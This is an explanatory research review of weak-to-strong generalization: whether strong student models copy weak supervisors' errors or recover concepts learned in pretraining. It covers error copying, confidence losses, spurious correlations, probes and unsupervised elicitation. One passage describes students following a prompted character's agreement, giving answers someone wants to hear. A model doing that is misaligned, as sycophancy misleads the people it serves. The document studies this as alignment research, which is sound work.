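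The number of labels a student needs could provide further evidence. Carlsmith estimates that picking out a concept the model already has takes about 50 bits or fewer. A yes-or-no label that is right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, carries at most about 0.12 bits of information about the correct answer, so 50 bits would take at least about 420 labels. A student that has to estimate thousands of weights from such labels should need many more. Rapid improvement from a few hundred weak labels would therefore favour selection over averaging, unless pretraining had already reduced the task to a handful of relevant features. The two explanations would then be hard to tell apart, because the student would be averaging out label errors within a representation that already contained most of the concept.

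## When the supervisor's errors are copied

*Learnable errors* are supervisor errors that follow a pattern the student can predict from the input. They can help separate the three explanations. A student that has adopted the intended concept should correct many of them, while a student that models its supervisor should copy them. A student that merely averages should also copy them once it has trained long enough to find the pattern. Burns and colleagues measured how often ordinary students repeated their supervisors' errors, then made artificial labels whose errors were easier or harder to predict.

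### What happens during ordinary training

Agreement between naive students and their supervisors was high on all three kinds of task and at every model size. If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, it must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and the student agrees with it on 80. At least 10 of those agreements must be on questions the supervisor got wrong, so the student has repeated at least a third of the supervisor's 30 errors.

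A student can make the same error as its supervisor without copying it, because some questions are hard for every model. A student trained on correct labels, the ceiling model, would get some of the same questions wrong. Measuring how much the weak labels contribute would require comparing the student with the ceiling model and counting only the additional errors the student shares with the supervisor.

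Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying, because the questions stay equally hard throughout. On reward modelling, the student's accuracy fell during training when it was much larger than its supervisor, but typically kept rising when the two models were closer in size. The fall began before the student had seen all the training data once, so it cannot be the usual kind of overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it has seen repeatedly. The student was apparently learning patterns in the supervisor's errors and applying them to new questions.

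Burns and colleagues estimated how much performance the strong model loses by copying the supervisor's errors, using correct labels to find the best point to stop training. Compared with training to the end, stopping there raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on reward modelling and about 0.15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, PGR was also about 0.10 higher than when training stopped at the highest agreement with the weak labels. These figures may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy.

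Copying errors late in training explains only a small part of the poor results on reward modelling. PGR was usually about 0.1, so even stopping training at the best point would leave most of the gap. The student may have been learning errors from the start, along with whatever made it more accurate, or the labels may have done little to elicit its existing knowledge. The accuracy curve is consistent with either explanation.

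The confidence loss made the choice of stopping point less important. On language tasks with a wide gap between supervisor and student, choosing that point with correct labels instead of weak ones raised PGR by about 0.15 under naive fine-tuning, but only by about 0.05 with the confidence loss. The loss also made students agree less with the supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. This suggests it did more than increase disagreement in general, which should have lowered agreement just as much where the supervisor was right.

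Small networks can lose nearly all their advantage over the supervisor through overtraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* reports experiments in which a student's error on new data fell almost to zero while it still disagreed with many of the weak labels. When training continued until the student fitted all of them, its error rose again to nearly the supervisor's level. Yao and colleagues instead derive that the error levels off at a value that depends on the supervisor's bias. Training for too long wastes computing power if the error levels off, but it makes the model worse if the error rises again, and developers without correct labels might not notice.

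### Equally accurate supervisors with different errors

A small language model's mistakes are only partly predictable. To separate the predictable part from the rest, Burns and colleagues kept the labels' accuracy fixed and varied the pattern of errors.

In the simplest test, the student and its supervisors were linear classifiers that used a fixed representation of science questions from a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family. The student could use every feature in the representation, while each supervisor could use only the first few, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The student was barely more accurate than the supervisors, and it agreed with them much more often than they were right.

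For comparison, the researchers randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match each supervisor's accuracy. The student now became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student recovered roughly the original supervisor's accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's learnable ones.

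These results are what we would expect from averaging. But the student was a new classifier that had to learn its weights from the weak labels. Only limited data and a light penalty on large weights kept it from fitting those labels perfectly, so little in its training favored correct answers over the supervisor's errors. The test shows that averaging does not remove learnable errors. Whether a language model's prior knowledge can remove them remains untested here.

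The next test therefore returned to the language datasets. For each one, the researchers started with correct labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would have got wrong. They chose the examples to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

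PGR varied widely between these sets of labels, although all were equally accurate. Students trained with randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved at first and learned its errors later. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students learned them much faster.

A student can copy errors of this kind without modeling its supervisor, by learning to reverse its answer when the prompt is long. Text length is easy to detect, so this exception is easy to learn. Real supervisors could easily have similar faults. For example, a tired reviewer might approve long programs without reading them to the end, and a student could learn this habit even if it could not predict anything else about the reviewer.

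### When copying is trivial

Burns and colleagues then made imitation as easy as they could. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought, so the student could fit the labels perfectly by repeating the verdict.

| Training | Mean PGR, original tasks | Mean PGR, verdict in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
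| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Adding the verdict only made the supervisor's answer easier to find. The students still knew as much about the questions, but nearly all the gain disappeared. This is strong evidence that knowing the right answer does not by itself lead a student to give it. These students' preference for the truth on the original tasks must have been weak enough for an easier rule to override it.

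The confidence loss still helped on several tasks but did little on most. A likely reason for the weak results is that a student that reads its answer from the prompt soon becomes confident in that answer, and the loss then reinforces it.

Few real cases would be this extreme. To imitate a person whose verdict is not in the prompt, a model has to work out what that person would think, which is harder than repeating a word. The experiment gives a rough idea of the worst case, and results with small-model supervisors may be near the best case. A human supervisor whom the model understands well would probably fall between the two.

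Models that have not been trained to copy labels do not always repeat a label they see. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) puts a human label for an item in the prompt, asks the model to label the same item, and treats disagreement as a sign that the human label may be wrong. This test would find no errors if models always copied the label. The students in the experiment by Burns and colleagues could also disagree with the labels they were given, but their training penalized them each time they did.

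### Leaving out the wrong labels

If learnable errors cause the problem, developers could train only on questions that the supervisor can answer reliably. Burns and colleagues tested this idea on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how well people do on them. They fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy puzzles, using rating cutoffs between 800 and 1,300. The models did well on the full test set and often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they were trained on. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

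The labels here were all correct, so copying errors cannot be the only obstacle. The models seem to have shifted towards solving the kind of puzzle they were trained on. Results were better on the language tasks, where large models trained only on easy questions often performed well on questions of all difficulties. For those tasks, the researchers defined a question as easy if even small models consistently answered it correctly, which may not match what people find easy.

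Developers also cannot easily know in advance whether a supervisor's errors are the kind a student will copy. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the inputs, the supervisors' answers and the resulting students are identical, and only the correct answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one situation and 3 lower in the other. A developer could not distinguish the two with any amount of unlabelled data, but could with a limited number of correct labels. Li and Cai show that this number depends on how much about the supervisors' errors remains unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

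### Errors that affect whole groups

Supervisors often make mistakes because two things usually occur together in their training data. If most pictures of cows show a pasture and most pictures of camels show a desert, a classifier may learn to look at the background and call a cow in the desert a camel. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what a stronger student learns from such a supervisor. They formed up to ten supervisor–student pairs from five pretrained vision models and trained only a classifier on top of each frozen model. They varied the share of minority images, such as cows in deserts, separately in the supervisor's training data and in the student's.

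When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, the student's advantage grew as its own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on heavily skewed data, the student still did better than the supervisor if its own data were just as skewed, but its advantage shrank as its data became more balanced. Balanced data usually help a classifier to ignore the background, but here they also included more of the images that the supervisor was likely to mislabel.

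Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression model. Let a, b and t be the minority shares in the supervisor's training data, the student's training data and the test data. Let m measure how far apart the two groups are compared with the variation within each, and let p be the number of ways in which the supervisor's representation can combine the relevant features with group features. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited data, then, apart from a common factor,

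supervisor's error = p + m(t − a)²

student's error = 1 + m(b − a)²

Suppose p is 3, m is 50, and minority cases make up 40 per cent of the supervisor's data and 50 per cent of the test data. The supervisor's error is 3 + 50 × 0.1² = 3.5. If minority cases also make up 40 per cent of the student's data, the student's error is 1. If they make up only 10 per cent, its error is 1 + 50 × 0.3² = 5.5, and it does worse than its supervisor however many labels it receives.

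The student in this example cannot represent how the supervisor's errors depend on the group. It learns the average of those errors over its own data, and that average is smallest when the data has the same mix of cases as the supervisor's training data. Averaging can therefore fail even when the student cannot copy the supervisor exactly.

Liu and colleagues recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the student a second time, using only the images it was most confident about. They also changed the loss so that a wrong label had less effect when the student confidently disagreed with it. The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The table gives the mean improvement over naive fine-tuning. "Worst group" is the group of images on which the student was least accurate.

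| Dataset | Features that usually occur together | Minority share in original data (%) | Improvement, all images (%) | Improvement, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | bird type and background | 5 | 7.0 | 21.1 |
| BFFHQ | age and gender | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| BG-COCO | cat or dog, indoors or outdoors | 5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet-9 | object and background | 0 | 11.7 | not defined |

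The improvement came only partly from the student's confidence picking out correct labels, as the confidence loss seems to do. Much of it came from discarding cases the supervisor handled badly. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, the confident subset contained a smaller share of minority images, so the student's data came to resemble the supervisor's more closely. On Waterbirds, keeping all the images in the second round lowered average accuracy by 4.8 percentage points in this setting, while going back to the ordinary loss lowered it by only 1.0. This filtering is useful, but the gain from it is not evidence that the student knew the right answers in the discarded cases.

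A supervisor may also have to label data unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the supervisor was trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled corrupted ones for the student. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the naive student was less accurate than its supervisor. On most of the other types, the student's gain over its supervisor was smaller than on ordinary photographs.

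The study's own method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors that started from different random parameters. The student first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree. Training then adjusts each supervisor's weight along with the student's parameters, and the most accurate supervisor usually ends up with the most weight. Without the first stage, an untrained student might favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble it. RAVEN can reduce errors that only one supervisor makes, but if all the supervisors make the same mistake, the student will learn it in the first stage.

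### Mistakes that people make

People's mistakes matter most for the argument about imitation, but the available tests are small or indirect.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in a prompt, with 53.8 per cent accuracy, and 100 test examples, with 60 per cent accuracy. Prompting a model with the 48 labelled examples did not bring out its full ability. The annotators' labels were also perfectly consistent, so a check for contradictions would not have found their mistakes.

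This result does not necessarily mean that the model copied the annotators, because the labels may have contained too little information for it to identify the concept they expressed. If the labels were yes-or-no answers with independent errors, a label with 53.8 per cent accuracy would carry about 0.004 bits of information about the correct answer, and 48 of them about 0.2 bits in total. A test of copying would need many more labels and a count of how often the model repeated the annotators' particular mistakes.

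Human misconceptions may be harder to learn from answers alone than the argument about imitation suggests. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to reproduce the errors of students who hold particular misconceptions. The models could not learn the misconceptions from final answers, no matter how many examples were used. They learned them only when the training data included the steps of the faulty solutions. Models that learned a misconception also applied it to problems where it did not belong, and solved fewer problems correctly. Mixing correct examples into the training data reduced this damage.

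The finding gives some reason to expect that a student model will not easily learn a human supervisor's faulty reasoning from labels alone. It is less reassuring when supervisors write out full solutions, because those would include the faulty steps. It also does not cover mistakes that require no procedure, such as repeating a popular myth.

Some kinds of error also seem to pass to a student more readily than others. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used a large language model to label names of people, places and other entities in text, and trained a smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa large, on the labels. The researchers then checked how many of the smaller model's errors on new text were in places where the language model also went wrong:

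| Error by the smaller model | Share where the language model also erred (%) |
|---|---|
| Marked only part of a name correctly | 81.1 |
| Missed a name | 78.9 |
| Marked something that was not a name | 63.4 |
| Gave a name the wrong type | 55.1 |

The student here was not the stronger model, so one would not expect it to correct its supervisor from prior knowledge. The shares also include passages that would confuse any model. Even so, the differences between the rows suggest that a single agreement figure can hide a lot of variation. For example, a labeller that regularly leaves out titles such as "Dr" follows a simple rule that a student can learn, while its confusions between types may be less regular.

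If the labels are unreliable, developers might rely more on what the model already favours. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that use either no labels or correct labels for easy questions only. They argue that the usual datasets make such methods look too good, because truth is the most salient feature in them, the answers are balanced, and every question has a definite answer. For each of these properties, they built datasets that lacked it. No method did reliably well on any of them, and combining methods recovered only part of the lost performance.

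Canavan and colleagues did not study training on a weak supervisor's labels, but the confidence loss also relies on what the student already favours. Its PGR of nearly 0.8 on the language tasks is therefore a poor guide to tasks where some other feature stands out more than correctness.

### Why larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that, for any given supervisor, larger students repeated fewer of its errors than smaller ones did, both on the language tasks and on reward modelling. They did not use early stopping in this comparison, and the trend remained when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting answers. The trend surprised them, given the larger models' greater capacity.

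On yes-or-no questions, a student that does not repeat its supervisor's error gives the right answer. Finding that larger students repeated fewer errors is therefore the same as finding that they were more accurate on the questions their supervisors got wrong. It is not separate evidence that they had stopped imitating. A larger model would also make fewer of those errors without any weak labels.

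One explanation is that larger models tend more strongly toward true answers. They can answer more of the questions correctly, and the intended concept may be more salient to them, so faulty labels have less influence. The other is that these students had no existing representation of their supervisors, and a larger student's own mistakes may resemble the supervisor's less. Burns and colleagues note that earlier work on training one model to match another also found close imitation surprisingly hard, even for models with enough capacity.

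The large gains from the confidence loss support the first reading, since the loss only reinforces answers the student already favours. The test with the verdict in the prompt supports the second, because the gain disappeared once imitation became trivial. The evidence best fits a combination of the two, in which larger students favour true answers to some extent, and this is enough to limit the copying of errors when the supervisor is hard to predict.

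Larger models should resist human errors even better if their resistance comes mostly from a preference for the truth, but the trend could reverse with human supervisors if it comes mostly from unfamiliarity with the supervisor's errors.

An experiment could test whether a student repeats more of its supervisor's errors after learning to predict that supervisor's answers, with its knowledge of the task unchanged. Researchers would continue pretraining two copies of the same pretrained model on the same questions. The first copy would see the supervisor's answers, marked with the supervisor's name. The second would see answers from an unrelated model that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes, marked with another name. The researchers would confirm that the first copy could now predict the supervisor's answers to new questions when asked for them, and that both copies reached the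 same accuracy when fine-tuned on correct labels. They would then fine-tune both copies on the supervisor's labels, without the name, and count how many of the supervisor's errors each one repeated. They would need to do this with students of several sizes.

If the preference for the truth explains the trend, both copies should repeat about the same number of the supervisor's errors, and larger students should still repeat fewer. If unfamiliarity explains it, the first copy should repeat many more errors than the second, and the difference should grow with student size because larger students can model the supervisor better. The second copy controls for the possibility that practice in reproducing any model's answers makes a student more likely to follow faulty labels.

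A version with human supervisors would be closer to the case that matters. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. Researchers could compare the children's labels with equally accurate labels from a small model. Pretraining would already have taught the student a good deal about how children think, so researchers would not need to add that knowledge artificially. But the children and the small model would have to make their mistakes on equally difficult questions, or the comparison would partly measure which questions the student already knew how to answer.

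## Whether the student must hold the concept beforehand

If weak labels only indicate which concept to use, the student must have learned that concept in pretraining. In the stronger sense of having a concept, the student might already be able to answer the questions correctly, so that training only changes which answers it gives. In the weaker sense, it might represent the inputs in a way that makes the concept easy to learn, as SentenceBERT did with film reviews, but still have to learn part of the concept from the labels. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by testing students before any training on weak labels, varying the amount of pretraining, and leaving out the labels.

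### Tasks the student may have met before

Burns and colleagues warn that *pretraining leakage* may have inflated their results. Their models learned from text written by people, who discuss many of the questions in the test datasets. For example, one dataset contains simple science questions, and Burns and colleagues consider it highly likely that the pretraining text included similar ones. A student pretrained on many such questions with good answers has in effect already been trained on the task.

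A superhuman model might have had no such practice at the tasks that matter most. Suppose it can tell whether a very complicated program is safe, but no person can. The pretraining text would contain no correct judgements of such programs, so the model would have had to work out how to tell safe ones from unsafe ones while learning something else. Burns and colleagues call this kind of knowledge latent and suspect it is harder to elicit.

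Some of this leakage will also help future models, because they will be trained on the great deal that people have written about honesty. But their training data won't show which answers are honest on questions that nobody can check. So the doubt is mostly about whether a familiar concept extends to unfamiliar cases, and less about whether the model has the concept.

### Asking the model directly

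If a strong model can already do a task, a suitable prompt may be enough to show it. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of the language tasks. They gave each model a short description of the task, such as an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer to a science question is correct and 0 if not, and in some tests they added five correctly labeled examples. Most of the models did poorly, but on many tasks the largest did about as well with five examples as after fine-tuning on correct labels.

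Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model science or ethics. The largest models must have acquired nearly all of the ability in pretraining. This is good evidence that they had these concepts in the stronger sense.

Prompting worked less well when a weak supervisor supplied the five labels, so bad examples did harm even though the prompt also described the task. With the largest students, prompting with these labels still matched or beat naive fine-tuning on weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either.

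Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because a prompt should work best when it resembles text the model was trained on. If so, the success of prompting is better evidence of knowledge that people have written down than of latent knowledge.

### Looking for the concept inside the model

Probes offer another way to look for a concept before training. If a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, the model already represents the difference in a simple form. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the last layer of the strong model and compared them with fine-tuning, averaging over some of the language tasks:

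| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, using correct labels | 72 |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe using correct labels | 78 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels | 82 |

The first probe fell short of the roughly 82 per cent it would have reached if the pretrained model's last layer had contained the whole solution in linear form. Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60 per cent of the difference. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's answers after naive fine-tuning, so the student represented the correct answers better than its output showed. Similarly, the models trained to give Bob's wrong answers still represented the right ones.

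The student may already have had the knowledge in another form, and fine-tuning may have brought it to the last layer. In the experiments with Bob, probes often worked best in the middle layers, so a probe on the last layer could easily miss something the model knows. The student may instead have learned part of the concept from the weak labels, many of which were right. The three averages are compatible with both explanations.

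Researchers could test how much of the improvement depends on the weak labels by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same questions with labels for some unrelated property, and then training a probe on correct answers. If that probe also reached 78 per cent, the gain would have come from exposure to the questions.

### Training on the text of the task

Training the student on a task's text without labels seems to help with reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning recovers only about a tenth of the gap. Before giving the student weak labels, Burns and colleagues trained it to predict the text of the conversations and the chatbot's answers. They left out the human preferences and included the answers that raters had ranked worst, so this step should not have revealed which answers people preferred.

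The extra step raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved the models trained on correct preferences, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. PGR still rose when they gave it to the weak supervisors too. When they also used correct labels to choose when to stop training, which a real supervisor could not do, PGR reached about 30 to 40 per cent.

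Burns and colleagues expected the extra step to make the task more salient to the student. They cite earlier work in which a model trained only to predict online reviews came to represent sentiment clearly. Their result fits this expectation, but they did not measure salience before and after the extra training. The step may instead have given the student better general representations of conversations, which would also help it average out the supervisor's errors. There may also have been some leakage, because some of the answers came from people or stronger models.

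### Vision models that had seen no labels

Burns and colleagues used image classification to test students without pretraining leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early neural network for recognizing objects. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels, so they had never seen an example of the task. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen network, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on another 10,000.

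| Student | AlexNet's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

ViT-B/8 gained more in absolute terms, but its ceiling was much higher, so its PGR was lower. The two classifiers also trained for different numbers of passes over the data, so the difference in PGR may not be due to the networks alone.

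These results show that a student can beat its supervisor even if its earlier training included no examples of people doing the task. But they are weak evidence that the student selects a concept in the stronger sense, because a network trained without labels has no information about which categories the experimenters will use. At most, it places similar pictures close together, and the classifier then has to learn which groups go with which label. Averaging should also work well in this situation, because pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly will surround many of the ones it got wrong.

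The students' pretraining mattered, since the classifier could use only what the frozen networks represented. The experiment suggests that good representations are enough for a substantial gain, even if the student cannot already do the task.

### From easy questions to hard ones

A model that already has a concept should be able to apply it to hard questions after seeing correct labels for easy ones. The chess results do not fit this prediction well, because training on easy puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

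The models may not have known how to solve the hardest puzzles, in which case they had no existing concept for the training to select. The easy puzzles may also have taught the models something narrower than finding the best move, such as looking for the kind of move that solves an easy puzzle.

Results on language tasks were more encouraging for large models, although including harder questions in training generally still raised accuracy. Burns and colleagues kept the number of examples the same and used only correct labels, so neither more data nor better labels can explain that improvement. They also had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier, over many pairs, then trained models on the easiest 30 or 50 per cent. These models did well on the harder questions. However, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as difficult even when the extra text made them easier for small models, so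 some of the questions counted as hard may have been easy.

### Following a student through pretraining

Yao and colleagues came closer to varying the student's prior knowledge directly. They used 154 released checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, with models of about one billion parameters as supervisors. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, so students from the same model had the same size and architecture and differed only in how much pretraining they had received. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or, in another dataset, more harmless.

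The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, failed to beat their supervisors. As pretraining continued, accuracy rose past the supervisor's and eventually levelled off with some fluctuation. Both model families showed this pattern on both datasets.

This is strong evidence that size alone does not produce weak-to-strong generalization in language models. It is less informative about which part of pretraining matters, because an early checkpoint lacks a good representation of helpfulness but also lacks grammar, vocabulary and most of what it needs to understand a conversation. Such a student might do badly even with correct labels. A more specific test would compare two students with similar general abilities, one of which was trained on text with most discussion of the relevant concept removed.

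Yao and colleagues also analyse a mathematical model in which pretraining is necessary. Each input is a list of d random numbers that vary more along one direction than along the others. The correct answer depends on the input's position along a target direction, v*, which may be close to the direction of greatest variation. They represent pretraining as *principal component analysis*, which finds the direction of greatest variation without using labels. This method cannot tell a direction from its opposite, so the weak labels are first used to choose between the two, which takes a single bit of information. The student then continues to learn from the weak labels by gradient descent.

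Without pretraining, the student would start in a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is almost certain to be nearly unrelated to the target. With 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. The theorem applies to functions for which a random starting point provides very little guidance, so the need for pretraining comes partly from the choice of a hard task. Gains without pretraining appear in other theories, which study tasks that suit an untrained student better. Yao and colleagues accept those results and limit their claim of necessity to language models.

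A student that starts close enough to the target does much better. Let w be its direction after T steps, and let τ be the correlation with the target that it needs at the start. If several other conditions hold, then, apart from a term that vanishes as d grows,

average of ‖w − v*‖² ≤ r^T · (2 − 2τ) + (1 − r^T) · B

Here r is slightly less than 1, and B depends on the learning rate and the supervisor's bias. The first term reflects where pretraining left the student, and it shrinks during training. The second term approaches B, so the bound comes to depend less on the student's pretraining and partly on the quality of its labels. The bound guarantees that the student ends up closer to the target than its supervisor only when the right-hand side is smaller than the supervisor's squared distance from the target.

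In one simulation, the supervisor had a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and the students started with correlations between 0.1 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 never caught up with the supervisor. Two directions of length 1 with correlation c have a squared distance of 2 − 2c, so the supervisor's squared distance from the target was 1. A student that started at 0.7 had a squared distance of 0.6, so it was closer to the target than its supervisor before it saw any weak labels. Its initial advantage therefore came from pretraining alone.

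Another simulation is better evidence that the labels themselves can help. A student whose pretraining direction had a correlation of only 0.4 with the target started out worse than its supervisor, but overtook it with a suitable learning rate. In this model, the student must already hold something related to the concept, but need not hold the concept itself.

### Elicitation without labels

If a model has a concept in the stronger sense, researchers might be able to elicit the concept without outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method called internal coherence maximization, in which a pretrained model labels its own training questions. The idea is that if a set of labels follows one concept the model understands, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. For example, if honesty counts as more harmless than lying, writing correct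 code should count as more harmless than cheating on its tests.

The method gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

where yᵢ is the label for question xᵢ, P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to it, I(D) counts contradictions and α sets the balance between the two terms. A simple contradiction would be labelling two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Without this second term, the search could raise the score by giving every question the same label.

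Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm improves one set gradually. It typically starts with eight questions labelled at random. At each step it picks a question, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labelled questions, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less and less often. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

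| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels (%) | Accuracy with outside labels (%) | Source of outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0 | 78.1 | correct answers |
| Recognizing true answers despite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9 | 92.0 | correct answers |
| Predicting a blog author's gender | 79.7 | 80.5 | correct answers |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0 | 65.5 | individual annotators |

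On the first three tasks, the model's own labels worked nearly as well as correct ones. The only outside information was the wording of the task and the rule about contradictions, so the concept must have come from pretraining. This is the clearest evidence that some models have the intended concept in the stronger sense.

Prompting the pretrained models did not reliably reveal the concepts they held. Even with a highly optimized prompt, their accuracy on mathematics, TruthfulQA and Alpaca was often no better than guessing. A failed prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept.

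Leakage could account for some of the success, because GSM8K and TruthfulQA had been public since 2021 and the researchers could not inspect the Llama models' pretraining text. They also used a version of the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, with data they say were certainly not in its pretraining text. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

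Two further tests suggest that the search finds a concept the model already favours. When all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, so the starting labels cannot have taught the model much. The researchers also flipped some correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as the model's own labels. Examples with these labels worked substantially less well in a prompt than examples with the model's own. By contrast, Burns and colleagues had found that students overcame random errors more easily than a weak supervisor's errors. The results probably differ because a model's own errors fit its understanding of the task, so they do not pull it towards a different rule.

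### When another concept stands out more

The method fails if the intended concept is not the one the model would choose for itself. To show this, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, a concept they describe as not salient. When they asked which of two poems was better without explaining the preference, the method did no better than guessing.

A language model can detect whether a poem contains the word "sun", but this one had no indication that "better" meant containing it. Labels would have provided that indication, and even faulty ones might have been enough. The failure therefore illustrates what a weak supervisor can contribute when the student already has the concept.

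Canavan and colleagues tested more realistic cases in which several concepts competed. In one dataset, each public statement has a label for whether it is true and an unrelated label for its political leaning. Most methods did well when the prompt asked for political leaning but poorly when it asked for truth. With comments from a news site, the methods tended to pick up toxicity even when the prompt asked about a different feature.

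The researchers also added distractions to pairs of mathematics solutions, one right and one wrong. In one version, a character in the prompt agreed with a solution chosen at random. In others, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or a different verb tense. The distractions that stood out most to the model also hurt performance the most. The character's agreement is particularly relevant because a student that follows it is giving an answer someone wants to hear.

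In these experiments, Canavan and colleagues replaced the full search for coherent labels with a method that takes less compute. It repeatedly puts the model's latest labels into its prompt and asks it to label the questions again. Earlier work had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy, so the results give strong reason for caution about the original method, but they don't test it directly.

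Correct labels for easy questions did not reliably solve the problem either. The researchers trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. Such labels can rule out a distraction only if relying on it would give wrong answers on the easy questions too. Training on statements about numbers does not teach a probe to ignore political leaning, for example, because none of those statements has a political leaning.

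### Whether anyone has measured salience

Canavan and colleagues attribute high accuracy on political leaning to political leaning being more salient than truth. This explanation is circular if the only evidence of salience is that training or searching selected the concept. It is more convincing when several different methods select the same feature, because the result is then less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm. But the methods could all still be selecting the feature because it is common or obvious in a particular dataset.

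With a better measure, researchers could predict the result before any weak training. Yao and colleagues come closest to this. They trained linear probes with correct labels on the pretrained checkpoints and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the weakly supervised students. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship accounts for. The probe figures cover the first 50 checkpoints.

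| Model and task | R², probe accuracy | R², ordinary evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probe accuracy was the better predictor in three of the four cases. However, Yao and colleagues describe their students as linear layers on top of a frozen model. If they trained them that way, each student was itself a linear probe, trained on weak labels instead of correct ones, so some correlation between student and probe performance was almost inevitable. Both would also improve as the model became better at understanding text in general.

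Probe accuracy is also limited as a measure of salience because it shows how easily a concept can be read from a model, but not whether the model will learn to use that concept over another in training. A probe might identify both the truth of a statement and its political leaning with 90 per cent accuracy, and the model might still favour political leaning whenever the labels fit both concepts.

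Researchers could compare two concepts more directly using the score from the search for coherent labels. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that a more coherent set of behaviours has a shorter description when the pretrained model supplies the prior. Researchers could therefore calculate how many bits the pretrained model needs to encode the labels for truth and the labels for political leaning on the same statements. The difference would measure how strongly the model favours one concept over the other before any further training.

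It would also give a rough prediction of how many weak labels should reverse that preference. Suppose that labels for political leaning take 20 fewer bits than labels for truth, and that a supervisor is right about the truth 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. On statements where the two concepts give different answers, each weak label provides an average of 0.4 × log₂(0.7/0.3), or about 0.49, bits of evidence for truth. About 41 such labels would make up the 20-bit difference. If the concepts disagree on half of all statements, the supervisor would need to label about 82 statements. Gradient descent may not follow this calculation, for the reasons that make any argument from description length uncertain. But the prediction can be made without knowing which concept the student eventually learned, so an experiment could prove it wrong.

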